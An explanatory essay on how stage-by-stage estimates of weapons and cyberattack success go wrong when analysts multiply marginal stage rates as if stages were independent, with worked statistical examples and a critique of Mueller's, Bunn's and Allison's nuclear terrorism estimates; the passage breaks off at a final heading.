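# Correlated stage success and actor selection in attack pathway estimates

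## How pathway estimates combine stages, and where independence enters

An attack pathway estimate is a stage-by-stage calculation of how likely a weapons attack is to succeed. The stages of a biological or nuclear attack might be planning, acquiring materials, making the weapon and delivering it. In a cyberattack, they might be getting into a network, spreading through it and doing the damage. The pathway is the full sequence of stages, and the attack succeeds only if the same actor (a person or a group) completes them all. An analyst assigns a probability to each stage and multiplies the probabilities together.

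The product of the stage probabilities is rarely the final estimate. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) multiply it by the number of attempts per year and the harm from one success to get expected harm per year. Any error in the product changes that figure by the same proportion.

Skill, money and persistence are forms of shared ability, meaning that they help an actor at several stages. Actors who reach a late stage are therefore stronger on average than those who set out. An analyst who multiplies stage success rates averaged over everyone who set out will usually underestimate the probability of completing the pathway.

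### Who makes these estimates, and why in stages

Terrorism analysts borrowed event trees from reactor safety engineering. These diagrams start from one initiating event and branch at each event that could follow. Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, describe the usual procedure, which is to break a plot into steps, consider each from the attacker's side, and multiply the probabilities along the branch. Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, sums over four kinds of attempt to acquire nuclear material, then multiplies by the chance of turning the material into a usable capability and the chance of delivering it. Bunn's inputs gave a 29% chance of a nuclear terrorist attack within a decade. Other people's inputs give very different results, and Downes and Hobbs found published annual estimates ranging from one in three billion to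 more than one in two.

AI developers and outside evaluators now build similar chains to learn how test results bear on risk. They care most about uplift, the increase in success that access to an AI system causes, given here as a ratio of success rates. OpenAI divides the making of a biological threat into five stages. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, taking their stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 tactics. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to about 1% if AI systems became good enough at coaching people in laboratory work and attack planning.

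Researchers estimate the risk of biological weapons attacks in stages mainly because they have too few successful attacks to estimate it directly. Anterola and colleagues put the base rate of successful sophisticated attacks in the modern era at effectively zero. There is evidence about individual stages, some of it from stage-wise studies, which measure success or uplift at separate stages rather than over the whole pathway. But Anterola and colleagues find that most existing tests of AI systems cover planning and parts of the technical work, and that there are no agreed tests for the late stages, where the potential consequences are highest.

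Splitting the pathway also helps where data are better. Righetti separates laboratory success from operational success because AI might help far more with one than the other, and because someone who can do the work in a proper laboratory may still fail to set one up unnoticed. Murray and colleagues want experts to find the exact number they disagree on. Bunn could identify the security of nuclear material as the chokepoint for policy, which a single overall probability would not have revealed. The drawback is that experts must answer many questions. For one ransomware scenario, with ten factors at five levels of AI capability, Murray and colleagues needed 50 estimates from each expert, and then a second round.

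### Marginal, conditional and end-to-end success

Take a pathway with three stages, A, B and C, and some population of actors who might attempt it.

The **marginal stage success rate** is the share of all actors in the population who would succeed at a stage if each attempted it. For stage C, the population includes actors who would never reach it.

The **conditional stage success rate** is the share who succeed at a stage among those who succeeded at every earlier one.

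**End-to-end success** is completion of every stage by the same actor. The chain rule of probability gives its rate:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

P(A and B and C) always equals P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B), whatever the actors are like. By definition, P(B given A) is P(A and B) divided by P(A), and P(C given A and B) is P(A and B and C) divided by P(A and B). Substituting these into the product cancels everything except P(A and B and C). For example, if 1,000 actors start, 95 pass A and 27 of those pass B, then the share that passes both is 95/1,000 × 27/95 = 27/1,000.

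The order of the factors is free as well, provided that each condition matches its place in the product. In practice analysts use that freedom. The US National Research Council (2008), in *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, remarked that analysts seldom assess the conditional probabilities in an event tree in chronological order. (The Council also judged that event trees alone were not enough to model terrorism, for reasons that go well beyond this one.)

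Multiplying the marginal rates is a different calculation:

P(A) × P(B) × P(C)

Multiplying the separate probabilities of success at stages A, B and C is sure to match the chain rule only if the stages are independent, meaning that success at some stages doesn't change the probability of success at the others. Then P(B given A) is just P(B), and P(C given A and B) is just P(C). The independence assumption fails if the people who pass A are better than average at B.

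### A thousand actors of two kinds

Suppose 1,000 actors attempt a three-stage pathway. A hundred of them are strong and have a 0.5 chance of success at each stage, while the other 900 are weak and have a 0.05 chance. These numbers are illustrative.

The marginal rate at every stage is (100 × 0.5 + 900 × 0.05) / 1,000 = 9.5%. An analyst who multiplies the marginal rates gets 0.095 × 0.095 × 0.095 = 0.086%, or about 0.9 successes among 1,000 actors.

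To get the true figure, follow each kind of actor through. The table gives expected numbers, hence the fractions (own calculation).

| | Strong actors left | Weak actors left | Total left | Success rate at this stage | Strong actors' share of those left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | | 10% |
| After stage one | 50 | 45 | 95 | 9.5% | 53% |
| After stage two | 25 | 2.25 | 27.25 | 29% | 92% |
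| After stage three | 12.5 | 0.11 | 12.6 | 46% | 99% |

About 12.6 actors, or 1.26%, complete all three stages, which is about 15 times the naive product. The chain rule gives the same answer from the conditional rates in the fifth column: 0.095 × 0.287 × 0.463 = 1.26%.

No actor in the example improves between stages, and the stages are equally hard. A strong actor's chance of success at stage three is 0.5 regardless of what came before, and a weak actor's is 0.05. The conditional success rate climbs from 9.5% to 29% to 46% only because weak actors drop out faster, so the actors who reach stage three are almost entirely strong. This change in the mix of actors is selection, and it would occur even if each actor's chances at the three stages were independent.

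In a second population, 1,000 identical actors each have a 9.5% chance at every stage. Here the naive product is right, and about 0.9 of them succeed. A researcher who measured the three stages separately, with fresh participants each time, would get 9.5% for every stage in both populations. The first population produces 12.6 successes rather than 0.9 because the same people tend to succeed at each stage, and marginal rates don't measure that, however large the samples.

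Conditioning only on success at the previous stage closes just part of the gap. Murray and colleagues write out the full chain rule, then ask experts for the chance of success at each tactic given success at the one before it. They argue that this gives the same overall probability when an attack needs every tactic. That holds if the expert pictures an actor who has passed every earlier stage, but not if the expert pictures someone who is good at stage two and has never faced stage one. In the example, 29% of all actors who would succeed at stage two would also succeed at stage three, compared with 46% of those who have passed both earlier stages. Using 29% for both stage two and stage three gives an end-to-end rate of 0.78%, still well below 1.26% (own calculation).

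Ignoring shared ability can also make an estimate too high. Some stages can be completed by any of several routes. For two such routes, Murray and colleagues use P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B), which they state for independent A and B. But an actor who can manage one route is more likely than average to manage the other, so the second route adds less than the formula implies. If stage one of the example had two routes, each with the same 0.5 and 0.05 chances, the formula would give 18.1%, but the true rate would be 16.3% (own calculation). This error is small compared with a factor of 15, but it means that assuming independence biases the answer down for stages that an actor must all complete, not for every part of a model.

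### How the assumption gets in

Analysts seldom state that they are assuming independence. Each probability in an event tree is by definition conditional on the events before it, as Downes and Hobbs point out, so multiplying them simply applies the chain rule. Independence enters when marginal rates are used in place of these conditional probabilities, which leaves the formula looking the same. An expert who rates a stage's difficulty in the abstract, without a description of who has reached it, will probably supply something close to a marginal rate, and so will a stage-wise study that recruits new people for each task.

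In their cyber model, Anterola and colleagues define each stage's probability as conditional on success at all earlier stages, and correctly say that the product is then exact. They also say that the values are not specific to a tier of attacker and that "cross-stage correlation is neglected". The conditional definition and the neglect of correlation cannot both fully apply to the same numbers, because probabilities that really were conditional on earlier success would already include the correlation. In their biological model, which has no values yet, they would set the probabilities separately for each tier of actor, so that the conditional rates include the effect of a team's shared laboratory skill. They leave open whether experts' answers would capture that effect.

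Righetti points out the independence assumption in a rough check on laboratory success. If a procedure has 14 hard steps, and the chance of a mistake at each is 3% (a rate from surgery), the chance of completing them all without a mistake is 0.97 to the fourteenth power, or 65%. Righetti warns in a footnote that this estimate is biased low, because a surgeon who has done ten operations well is probably a good surgeon and has better than average odds on the eleventh.

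Bunn's formula allows for differences between actors. The factors for making and delivering a weapon are indexed by group, so a capable group could have high values on both. Downes and Hobbs complain that analysts who apply event trees to nuclear terrorism still treat the groups as generic, even though al-Qaeda and the Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo, which both considered nuclear terrorism, differed in structure, finances and aims.

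### Four responses

An analyst who has a set of stage rates and suspects that success at one stage is correlated with success at the next has four options.

One way to handle dependence between stages is to multiply their probabilities anyway and treat the result as approximate, on the grounds that the size of the dependence is unknown and other errors may be larger. Another is to estimate each stage's conditional probability, considering only actors who have passed the earlier stages. Righetti does this by estimating operational success given laboratory success, rather than operational success in general.

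The analyst can also divide the actor population by ability, calculate the probability that each group completes the whole pathway, and average the results, weighted by each group's share of the population. In the example, this gives 0.1 × 0.5³ + 0.9 × 0.05³, or 1.26% (own calculation). This method doesn't need conditional rates, but it does require knowing or guessing how ability is distributed.

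An analyst can also estimate the whole pathway directly instead of combining stage estimates. In cybersecurity, this is already possible for AI agents working alone. Anterola and colleagues cite a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which Anthropic's Mythos Preview model completed from start to finish in 6 of 10 attempts in 2026. For biological weapons, they found no standardised full-pathway test that outsiders could replicate.

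## How shared ability changes joint success and who remains

The choice among the four responses depends partly on how far the naive product can be from the truth, and in which direction. A simple model gives both. Let t be a single number for an actor's shared ability. An actor of ability t succeeds at stage one with probability p1(t), at stage two with probability p2(t), and so on. The model assumes that none of these probabilities falls as t rises and that, for any given actor, the outcomes at different stages are independent.

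An actor of ability t therefore completes all n stages with probability p1(t) × p2(t) × … × pn(t). Write E[…] for the average over every actor in the population. The true end-to-end rate is an average of products, and the naive figure is a product of averages:

True rate = E[p1(t) × p2(t) × … × pn(t)]

Naive product = E[p1(t)] × E[p2(t)] × … × E[pn(t)]

The true rate is at least as large as the naive product for any distribution of ability, not just in a model with normally distributed ability and a pass mark at each stage.

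### Why the gap cannot be negative

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. So for two stages, the true rate minus the naive product is Cov(p1(t), p2(t)). We still need to show that this covariance can't be negative.

Pick two actors at random, with abilities s and t. Whichever has the higher ability does at least as well at both stages, so the differences p1(t) − p1(s) and p2(t) − p2(s) never have opposite signs:

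(p1(t) − p1(s)) × (p2(t) − p2(s)) ≥ 0

Now multiply out and average over all such pairs. The terms p1(t)p2(t) and p1(s)p2(s) each average E[p1(t)p2(t)]. The two cross terms combine one actor's chance at stage one with an unrelated actor's chance at stage two, so each averages E[p1(t)] × E[p2(t)]. That leaves

2 × E[p1(t)p2(t)] − 2 × E[p1(t)] × E[p2(t)] ≥ 0

The left side is twice the covariance, which completes the proof. The inequality is due to the Russian mathematician Chebyshev.

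For example, suppose half the actors have a 10% chance of success at every stage and the other half have a 30% chance. The marginal rate is 20% at each stage, so the naive product for two stages is 4%. The true rate is the average of 1% and 9%, or 5%. The difference of one percentage point is the covariance between success at the two stages (own calculation).

For three stages, we can treat stages one and two as a single stage with success chance p1(t) × p2(t). That chance also never falls as t rises, so the two-stage result applies to the combined stage and stage three. Repeating this step extends the result to any number of stages.

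The result doesn't depend on combining skill, money and persistence into one number, which is a strong simplification. In *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*, Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1966) called a set of random variables "associated" if Cov(F, G) ≥ 0 for every pair of non-decreasing functions F and G of those variables. They proved that independent variables are associated, and that non-decreasing functions of associated variables are also associated. If the yes-or-no outcomes of the stages are associated, the probability of success at every stage is at least the product of the separate probabilities. The 1966 report covered variables that take finitely many values, and *Association of Random Variables, with Applications* (1967) gave the general theory.

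The naive product is therefore still never too high when an actor has several separate attributes, provided that the attributes are independent or associated, more of any attribute never lowers the chance of success at any stage, and the remaining luck is independent. The same theory gives a matching inequality for failure at every stage, which explains why assuming independence overstates an actor's chances when any one of several routes is enough.

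Esary and colleagues wanted the result for machines. Engineers can calculate a lower bound on a system's reliability by multiplying the reliabilities of certain groups of parts, and association guarantees that the product is no higher than the true figure. An underestimate is usually acceptable for a machine's reliability, but it is dangerous when an analyst is estimating how reliably attackers succeed.

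### More stages and a wider spread of ability

The table shows the true rate divided by the naive product for four populations. In each, the marginal rate is 20% at every stage, and half the actors have the lower chance of success and half the higher (own calculation).

| Chances of the two halves | 2 stages | 3 stages | 5 stages | 10 stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 20% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
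| 15% and 25% | 1.06 | 1.19 | 1.6 | 4.7 |
| 10% and 30% | 1.25 | 1.75 | 3.8 | 29 |
| 5% and 35% | 1.56 | 2.7 | 8.2 | 135 |

Each extra stage multiplies the ratio by the conditional success rate at that stage divided by the marginal rate. In the third row, the conditional rates rise from 20% to 25% to 28% and approach 30%, so each new stage eventually multiplies the ratio by about 1.5. The gap in percentage points shrinks, from 1 point at two stages to 0.6 at three, because both figures approach zero.

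Variation in the actors' chances raises their average joint success because raising a number to a power exaggerates differences. Over three stages, an actor with a 30% chance at each finishes 2.7% of the time, one with 20% finishes 0.8% of the time and one with 10% finishes 0.1% of the time. If two actors start at 20% and one moves to 30% while the other moves to 10%, the first gains 1.9 percentage points of joint success and the second loses 0.7. For two equally hard stages, the actors' average chance of finishing both is 1 + CV² times the square of their average chance at one stage, where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the actors' chances at one stage divided by their mean.

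Counting every stage in the analyst's diagram can overstate the effect of shared ability, because a stage that everyone passes at the same rate has zero covariance with the others and adds nothing to the ratio. The ratio also depends on whether the same ability helps at every stage. For six stages with the third row's chances, the true rate is 5.7 times the naive product if one ability affects all six. If three stages depend on one ability and three on a second, independent ability, the factor is 1.75 × 1.75, or 3.1 (own calculation).

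Correlated success across stages doesn't show how many abilities are involved. Ellis and Sijtsma (2023), in *A Test to Distinguish Monotone Homogeneity from Monotone Multifactor Models*, studied the equivalent problem in psychological testing, where the stages are test questions. They showed that data produced by several independent abilities also pass several of the standard checks for a single underlying ability, including non-negative correlations between questions.

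### Bounds that assume nothing about dependence

Suppose an analyst knows the marginal rates p1 to pn and nothing else. The end-to-end rate then has to lie in this range, known as the Fréchet bounds:

max(0, p1 + … + pn − (n − 1)) ≤ end-to-end rate ≤ the smallest of p1, …, pn

The upper bound holds because everyone who completes the pathway has passed its hardest stage. The lower bound comes from adding the shares of actors who would fail each stage, which total n − (p1 + … + pn). The share who would fail at least one stage cannot exceed this total, and equals it when no actor fails more than one. The share who complete the pathway is therefore at least 1 minus the total. If that result is negative, possibly nobody completes it.

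If the success rate at each of three stages is 20%, the share of actors who complete the pathway can be anywhere from 0 to 20%, and naively multiplying the rates gives 0.8% (own calculation). The share is 20% if the same fifth of actors would pass every stage, and 0 if a different fifth would pass each one. Assuming that greater ability never lowers the chance of passing a stage raises the minimum to 0.8%, but the maximum is still 25 times that.

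Dependence between stages matters little when success rates are high. Three stages at 99% each have a joint success rate between 97% and 99% whatever the dependence, and multiplying the rates as if the stages were independent gives 97.03% (own calculation). Engineers mostly work with rates this high, and Esary and colleagues remark that their product bound is a good approximation when components are reasonably reliable. The independence assumption can be furthest off at the low success rates typical of attack pathways.

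### Who is left after each stage

Bayes' rule gives the mix of actors who pass stage one:

share with ability t among those who pass = starting share with ability t × p1(t) / E[p1(t)]

Types with an above-average chance of passing become more common among the actors who remain, and types with a below-average chance become rarer. After several stages, the formula uses the product of the type's chances at those stages instead of p1(t), and the average of that product instead of E[p1(t)]. *Unobserved population heterogeneity* (Vaupel and Missov, 2014) uses the same formula for the people still alive at a given age, with survival to that age in place of success.

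With two types of actor, it is easier to work in odds. Each stage multiplies the odds of strong to weak actors by the ratio of their success chances. In the earlier example, which began with 100 strong and 900 weak actors, a ratio of ten at each of three stages took the odds from 1:9 to 1,000:9. Because only the ratio matters, a stage that strong actors pass 1% of the time and weak actors 0.1% changes the odds as much as one they pass 50% and 5% of the time. A stage with chances of 99% and 90% hardly changes the odds, because the ratio is only 1.1.

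The conditional success rate at stage two follows directly:

E[p1(t)p2(t)] / E[p1(t)] = E[p2(t)] + Cov(p1(t), p2(t)) / E[p1(t)]

The last term is the effect of selection. In the population with chances of 10% and 30%, it is 1% divided by 20%, or 5 percentage points. This raises the success rate at stage two from 20% to 25%, and three-quarters of the actors who attempt that stage come from the stronger half (own calculation).

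### Frailty

Demographers had to deal with selection because the people most likely to die tend to die first. Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979), in *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*, built life tables for populations whose members differ in frailty, meaning their unobserved susceptibility to death. They concluded that standard life tables, which ignore these differences, underestimate how fast individuals age. Each person grows more likely to die, but the death rate of the whole cohort rises more slowly because the survivors are increasingly the less frail members. In an attack pathway, failing a stage corresponds to dying, and ability is the opposite of frailty.

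Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, collected cases in which a group's rate changes although its members' rates don't. For example, released prisoners reoffend less often the longer they have been out. This pattern can appear without any individual gradually reforming, if some are already reformed at release and others are incorrigible. In their numerical example, 80% of a cohort has a constant hazard (the rate at which those still in the group leave it) of 0.06, and the rest have 0.01. The cohort's hazard starts at 0.05 and falls to about 0.014 by the end of the period they plot (own calculation), because members with the higher hazard tend to leave sooner. The success rate in the earlier example rose for the same reason.

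Selection can also hide real improvement. Vaupel and Yashin point out that finding a given amount of oil took more and more drilling over the previous century. Geologists may have been getting better throughout, but the biggest and easiest fields tend to be found first, leaving smaller and harder ones.

Selection also distorts comparisons between groups, even in randomised trials. Suppose a treatment helps only frail people and lowers their hazard by a fixed amount. Frail people die off in both arms of the trial, so the measured benefit fades towards zero, although the treatment still helps each surviving frail person as much as before. If the treatment works for only some people, and they are otherwise no different from the rest, the measured benefit grows instead, because those people make up a growing share of the treated survivors. Commenges (2019), in *Causality without potential outcomes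 and the dynamic approach*, adds that an apparent effect can even reverse if a study begins late enough, and suggests this as one possible reason why obese diabetics have appeared to die at lower rates than thinner ones. Similarly, two groups of actors randomised at the start of a pathway may no longer be comparable by stage three.

### Skill, luck and learning

If every actor has the same chance of passing a stage, p1(t) equals its average and Bayes' rule multiplies every share by one. A stage that one actor in a hundred passes by luck therefore removes 99% of actors but leaves the mix of abilities unchanged, apart from sampling noise. Although the few who pass have a perfect record, their prospects are the same as those of the actors who failed.

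Success at most stages depends on both ability and luck, and the variance of the outcomes can be split between the two. If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the variance of the scores is the variance of the actors' chances plus the average variance that luck adds for a given actor. With equal numbers of actors at chances of 10% and 30%, the total is 0.16, of which ability contributes 0.01 and luck 0.15 (own calculation). Ability thus accounts for about 6% of the variance, and 0.06 is also the correlation between success at one stage and success at another. In this population, the naive product is too low by a factor of 3.8 over five stages and 29 over ten, even though a researcher might well dismiss a correlation that small.

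Luck leaves the mix of remaining actors unchanged only if it is independent at each stage. An actor who gets money by chance before stage one and still has it at stage three has a lasting advantage, which counts as shared ability even though it came from luck.

Learning differs from selection in that going through stage one makes an actor better at stage two. Vaupel and Missov give a formula that splits any change in a group's death rate into a change in the survivors' own risk and a change in who the survivors are. The same split can be applied to attack stages. Suppose two stages are equally hard, 20% of all actors pass stage one, and 28% of those actors pass stage two. If the actors who passed stage one had an average 25% chance of passing it, then selection accounts for 5 points of the 8-point rise and learning for 3 (own calculation).

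The 25% is hard to find because nobody observes an actor's chance directly. Labour economists face the same problem with unemployment. People who have been out of work for longer are less likely to find a job in any given month, partly because the most employable have already left and partly because long unemployment discourages people and puts employers off. A common remedy is to compare each person with their own earlier record. *Estimating Duration Dependence in Job Search* (Zuchuat, 2025) shows that this can fail badly when the outcome is tied to leaving the sample. If a person's record ends in the month they find a job, every completed record consists of failures followed by one success, so the person seems to improve even if time has no effect.

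Attack pathways have the opposite problem. An actor who fails has a record of successes followed by one failure, so comparing each actor's later attempts with their earlier ones would suggest that actors get worse. An experiment could avoid this by sending a random half of its participants straight to stage two and letting everyone in the other half attempt it after stage one, even if they failed stage one. Average ability is then the same in both halves, so any difference at stage two comes from the experience of stage one.

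The distinction between selection and learning matters when conditions change. If stage one became trivial for everybody, the weaker half would no longer drop out there, and selection would stop raising the success rate at stage two. In the example without learning, that rate would fall from 25% back to 20%. A gain from learning could remain if actors still learned as much from the easier stage.

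### When the naive product is too high

All of this depends on the assumption that whatever helps at one stage never hurts at another. Several features of real attacks could make that assumption false.

A fixed budget can make success at one stage negatively correlated with success at another, because money or time spent on stage one isn't available for stage two. Joag-Dev and Proschan (1983), in *Negative Association of Random Variables with Applications*, developed the theory of variables that tend to move in opposite directions. The probability that all such variables are high is at most the product of their separate probabilities. Their examples include the Dirichlet distribution, a standard model for dividing a fixed total at random. Suppose each actor can fund only one of two stages, half choose each, and the chance of success is 40% at a funded stage and 10% at an unfunded one. The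 marginal success rate is then 25% at each stage, and multiplying the two rates gives 6.25%, but every actor's chance of passing both stages is 4% (own calculation).

This assumes that all the actors have the same budget. If budgets differ, richer actors can fund both stages and the poorest can fund neither, which tends to make the naive product too low. If a quarter can fund both, a quarter can fund neither, and half can fund only one, the two effects cancel and the naive product is correct (own calculation). Whether competition for money makes the naive product too high therefore depends on how much the actors' budgets vary compared with how differently they split them.

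Detection can also make joint success less likely than the marginal rates suggest. Every stage takes time and leaves traces, so an actor at stage three can be detected because of what they did in stages one and two. A marginal rate measured on people who start fresh at stage three omits that risk. If a fresh actor has a 50% chance at any stage, and each completed stage cuts the chance at later ones by a fifth, the chance of completing three stages is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.32, or 6.4%, about half the naive 12.5% (own calculation). Selection may also leave weaker groups in the later stages, if large, well-funded groups attract more attention than small ones and the authorities stop them first. Vaupel and Yashin describe a similar effect in a market where the price of tomatoes falls through the day because customers take the best ones early, even though the tomatoes don't spoil.

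Skills can also be specialised. Someone who spent ten years getting good at one kind of work had less time to learn another. A group can recruit both kinds of specialist, so the problem is worse for people acting alone.

The way an analyst defines the population can produce the same pattern. Holland and Rosenbaum (1985), in *Conditional Association and Unidimensionality in Monotone Latent Variable Models IRT*, proved that if a single ability drives success on every test item, the results must show a strong form of positive dependence, which researchers can check for. This dependence must hold even among people selected by their results on other items, but it can fail when success depends on two abilities. Ellis and Sijtsma explain that among people with the same total of two independent abilities, those with more of one have less of the other. They also quote the psychologist Louis Guttman's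 "first law of intelligence", under which any two intelligence items have a non-negative correlation in a population "not artificially selected".

An analyst who studies only "moderately capable" actors makes this kind of selection. Suppose skill and money are independent, and half of all actors are high in each. Stage one depends on skill and stage two on money, and an actor has a 50% chance of passing a stage with the relevant attribute and a 10% chance without it. Across the whole population, the success rate at each stage is 30%, and the naive product of 9% is correct. Among actors with exactly one of the two attributes, both rates are still 30% and the naive product is still 9%, but each actor's true chance of passing both stages is 50% × 10%, or 5% (own calculation).

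When negative dependence makes the naive product too high, the error has no upper limit as a ratio, because the true rate can be zero, but it is small in percentage points when success rates are low. With three stages at 20% each, the naive product is 0.8%, so it can be at most 0.8 points too high, but positive dependence can make it up to 19.2 points too low (own calculation). The largest possible underestimate of expected harm in this example is therefore 24 times the largest possible overestimate.

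## The case for multiplying stage estimates as if they were independent

Multiplying marginal rates can give an answer that is badly wrong, and usually too low. Analysts who do it anyway have some good reasons.

One argument for multiplying stage estimates is that the result is easy to check. Anyone who has the inputs can redo the calculation, change one input and see how much the answer changes. Bunn's model of nuclear terrorism contains an error that readers can find this way, but that nobody could find in an expert's overall hunch. Bunn considers a counterterrorism policy that removes a fifth of the capable groups and makes the rest 40% less likely to succeed, and reports that the chance of an attack within ten years falls from 29% to 9.4%. The working starts from 0.034, the chance of an attack in a given year, but it should start from 0.056, the chance that a single attempt succeeds.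 With 0.056, the answer is about 15% (own calculation).

A critic can also dispute one stage rate without disputing the others. These advantages are reasons to multiply stage rates, but they don't support assuming independence, because products of conditional rates have them too. Bunn's inputs are conditional rates of this kind.

The argument for independence in particular is that hardly anyone has measured dependence, which requires observing the same actors at several stages. A pathway with twenty stages has 190 pairs, and even knowing the correlation for every pair wouldn't determine the chance of passing all twenty. An analyst who adjusts for dependence without data is guessing, and can get almost any answer between the Fréchet bounds by changing the guess.

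Errors in the stage rates may also be larger than the error from ignoring dependence. If one analyst estimates a one in two chance of success at each of twenty stages and another estimates one in three, their overall estimates differ by a factor of about 3,300 (own calculation).

### Mueller's twenty barriers

The best-known estimate made by multiplying stage probabilities comes from the dispute over nuclear terrorism. In *The Atomic Terrorist*, the political scientist Mueller (2008) responded to officials and scholars who considered an attack likely. He listed about twenty barriers between a terrorist group and a nuclear explosion, and put the chance of getting past them all at less than one in a million. *Atomic Obsession* (Mueller 2010) gives the full arithmetic.

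The twenty barriers run from obtaining nuclear material to setting off a finished weapon. With even odds at each barrier, a single attempt has one chance in 1,048,576 of passing them all. With a one in three chance at each, which Mueller considers more realistic, it has one chance in about 3.5 billion. A hundred attempts with even odds at each barrier would have about one chance in 10,000 of producing a success, though Mueller thinks one could envision a dozen or so attempts at most.

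The reasoning behind multiplying stage estimates is that an attacker has to get past every barrier, so defenders need to stop the attacker only once. The security analyst Michael Levi built a theory of defence on this asymmetry. According to a review from the Arms Control Association, Levi argues that several layers of defence can work well together even if each is fairly weak. In Levi's example, which Mueller quotes, a group with an 80% chance of passing each of ten barriers has about a 10% chance of passing them all. But weak layers combine this way only if they tend to stop different groups. If the same fifth of groups would fail at every barrier, ten barriers would stop no more groups than one.

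Mueller wrote that the list of barriers was meant to make them "independent, or effectively independent". The argument is that completing one task does little to complete the next. Equipping a workshop, for instance, is a separate job from recruiting people to work in it. This is a reason to think that one success doesn't cause another, but not that the two are statistically independent, because a rich and well-organised group is likely to be better at both.

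Mueller concedes that the barriers may not be statistically independent but argues that this wouldn't matter, because even if the estimate of one in 3.5 billion were a thousand times too low, the chance would still be only one in 3.5 million. Mueller's example of a link between barriers is a group that picks loyal recruits over skilled ones, which makes the plot harder to detect but the weapon less likely to work. Such trade-offs tend to make a naive product too high. The more worrying possibility is a group that is good at finding people who are both loyal and skilled.

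The remaining possibility is that the odds were meant to be conditional, or so generous that dependence could be ignored. Mueller doesn't define the 50% as a rate among groups that have passed the earlier barriers. He does call it heavily biased in the terrorists' favour, because he thinks the true odds at almost every barrier are "surely much worse".

Generous odds could remove the need for independence. If a group that had passed every earlier barrier never had more than an even chance at the next, then by the chain rule the chance of passing all twenty would be at most one in 1,048,576, however strongly the outcomes were correlated. This is the best defence of the calculation, but it requires 50% to be generous for the few groups that reach, for example, the fifteenth barrier, not just for terrorist groups in general. Mueller never separates these two claims, and the claim about terrorist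 groups in general is much easier to believe.

### What the critics disputed

Allison (2009), in *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics*, said that Mueller's approach "misunderstands probabilistic risk assessment". A group would have to complete some of the twenty steps before it could try to acquire material, so the success rate at those steps is 100% for any group making an attempt. Allison argued that other steps are unnecessary.

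Removing steps greatly raises the product. With even odds at each remaining step, the chance of success is about one in 33,000 if five steps are removed and about one in 1,000 if ten are removed (own calculation). Both are far below Allison's own estimate of a more than 50% chance of an attack within a decade if governments did no more than they were doing in 2004. Allison offers that estimate as a best judgement, without calculating it by stages.

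One objection in the reply implies correlation, though the reply doesn't mention it. Mueller assumes that the owners of stolen material would notice the theft and that the police would be on high alert from then on. Allison answers that in 18 documented trafficking cases nobody had reported the seized material missing. Whether anyone is looking for the group affects its chances at many later barriers, so success at those barriers would be correlated even if all groups were equally capable. Mueller accepts that the alarm matters this much, and recommends reliable inventories of nuclear material because a prompt alarm would set off an international search.

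Bunn's model predates both and has a very different structure. It leaves out groups with no chance of success. Its numerical example has two capable groups, each with a 30% chance of making a serious attempt in any year. An attempt has only three stages. The group has a 20% chance, averaged over four routes, of acquiring a weapon or material. If it does, it has a 40% chance of ending up with a working weapon, and if it gets one, a 70% chance of delivering and detonating it. The product is 5.6% per attempt, about the same as passing four barriers with a 50% chance at each. Mueller's twenty barriers would give the same figure if groups had an 87% chance of passing each one (own calculation).

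Per attempt, Bunn's 5.6% is about 59,000 times Mueller's one in a million. Dependence between stages may explain some of the difference. Bunn's 40% is a single estimate covering all the work between having the material and having a weapon, so an expert who supplies it can allow for groups good at one part of that work tending to be good at the rest. But Bunn may simply think the work is easier than Mueller does. The two sets of numbers aren't enough to separate these explanations.

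Bunn's inputs are also estimates rather than measurements. Downes and Hobbs point out that the estimates for black-market purchases rest on two groups, al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, neither of which succeeded in buying nuclear material. Bunn invites readers who disagree to put in their own numbers, and the short chain limits how much those numbers can change the result. Halving both the chance of acquisition by every route and the chance of turning the material into a weapon lowers the ten-year figure from 29% to 8%, whereas halving all twenty of Mueller's rates would divide his result by about a million.

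In a 2018 NDU Press article, Allison asked whether the 2004 estimate had been wrong, since no attack had come. But if the chance of an attack in a decade were just over 50%, a decade without one would still happen almost half the time. It would happen 71% of the time on Bunn's figures and almost always on Mueller's. One decade without an attack is therefore weak evidence, favouring Mueller's estimate over Allison's by a factor of about two and over Bunn's by 1.4 (own calculation).

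### Nine orders of magnitude

Downes and Hobbs used estimates from Mueller and Allison as the ends of a range up to nine orders of magnitude wide. They describe both figures as annual, but Mueller's is per attempt and Allison's is per decade. Allison's 50% chance per decade is about 7% per year. At 0.6 attempts a year, as in Bunn's example, Mueller's lower figure is about one in six billion per year, which still leaves a gap of more than eight orders of magnitude. With Mueller's higher figure, which assumes even odds at each stage, the gap shrinks to about five (own calculation). So more than three of the nine orders of magnitude come from Mueller's choice between a one in two and a one in three chance of success at each stage.

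This supports the claim that errors in the stage rates can be enormous, and Downes and Hobbs go further. They call nuclear terrorism a "virtual risk", one with so little relevant data that no analyst can give it a meaningful probability. They object mainly to event trees treating terrorists like machine parts with fixed failure rates, and less to the independence assumption. Real groups adapt. After airports installed metal detectors, for example, hijackings fell but hostage-taking and assassination attempts rose. An analyst who assigns a probability to each step has to guess how a group will respond to obstacles, which is what the model was supposed to work out.

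They still think such models can help experts find out where they disagree and why, and that rough numbers are good enough for this. But a product of marginal rates is poorly suited to revealing disagreement about dependence between stages, because dependence isn't one of its inputs. Two experts could agree on all twenty rates and still give very different chances of an attack, because one treats the stages as independent and the other expects a few capable groups to pass nearly all of them.

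### Twenty barriers and two kinds of group

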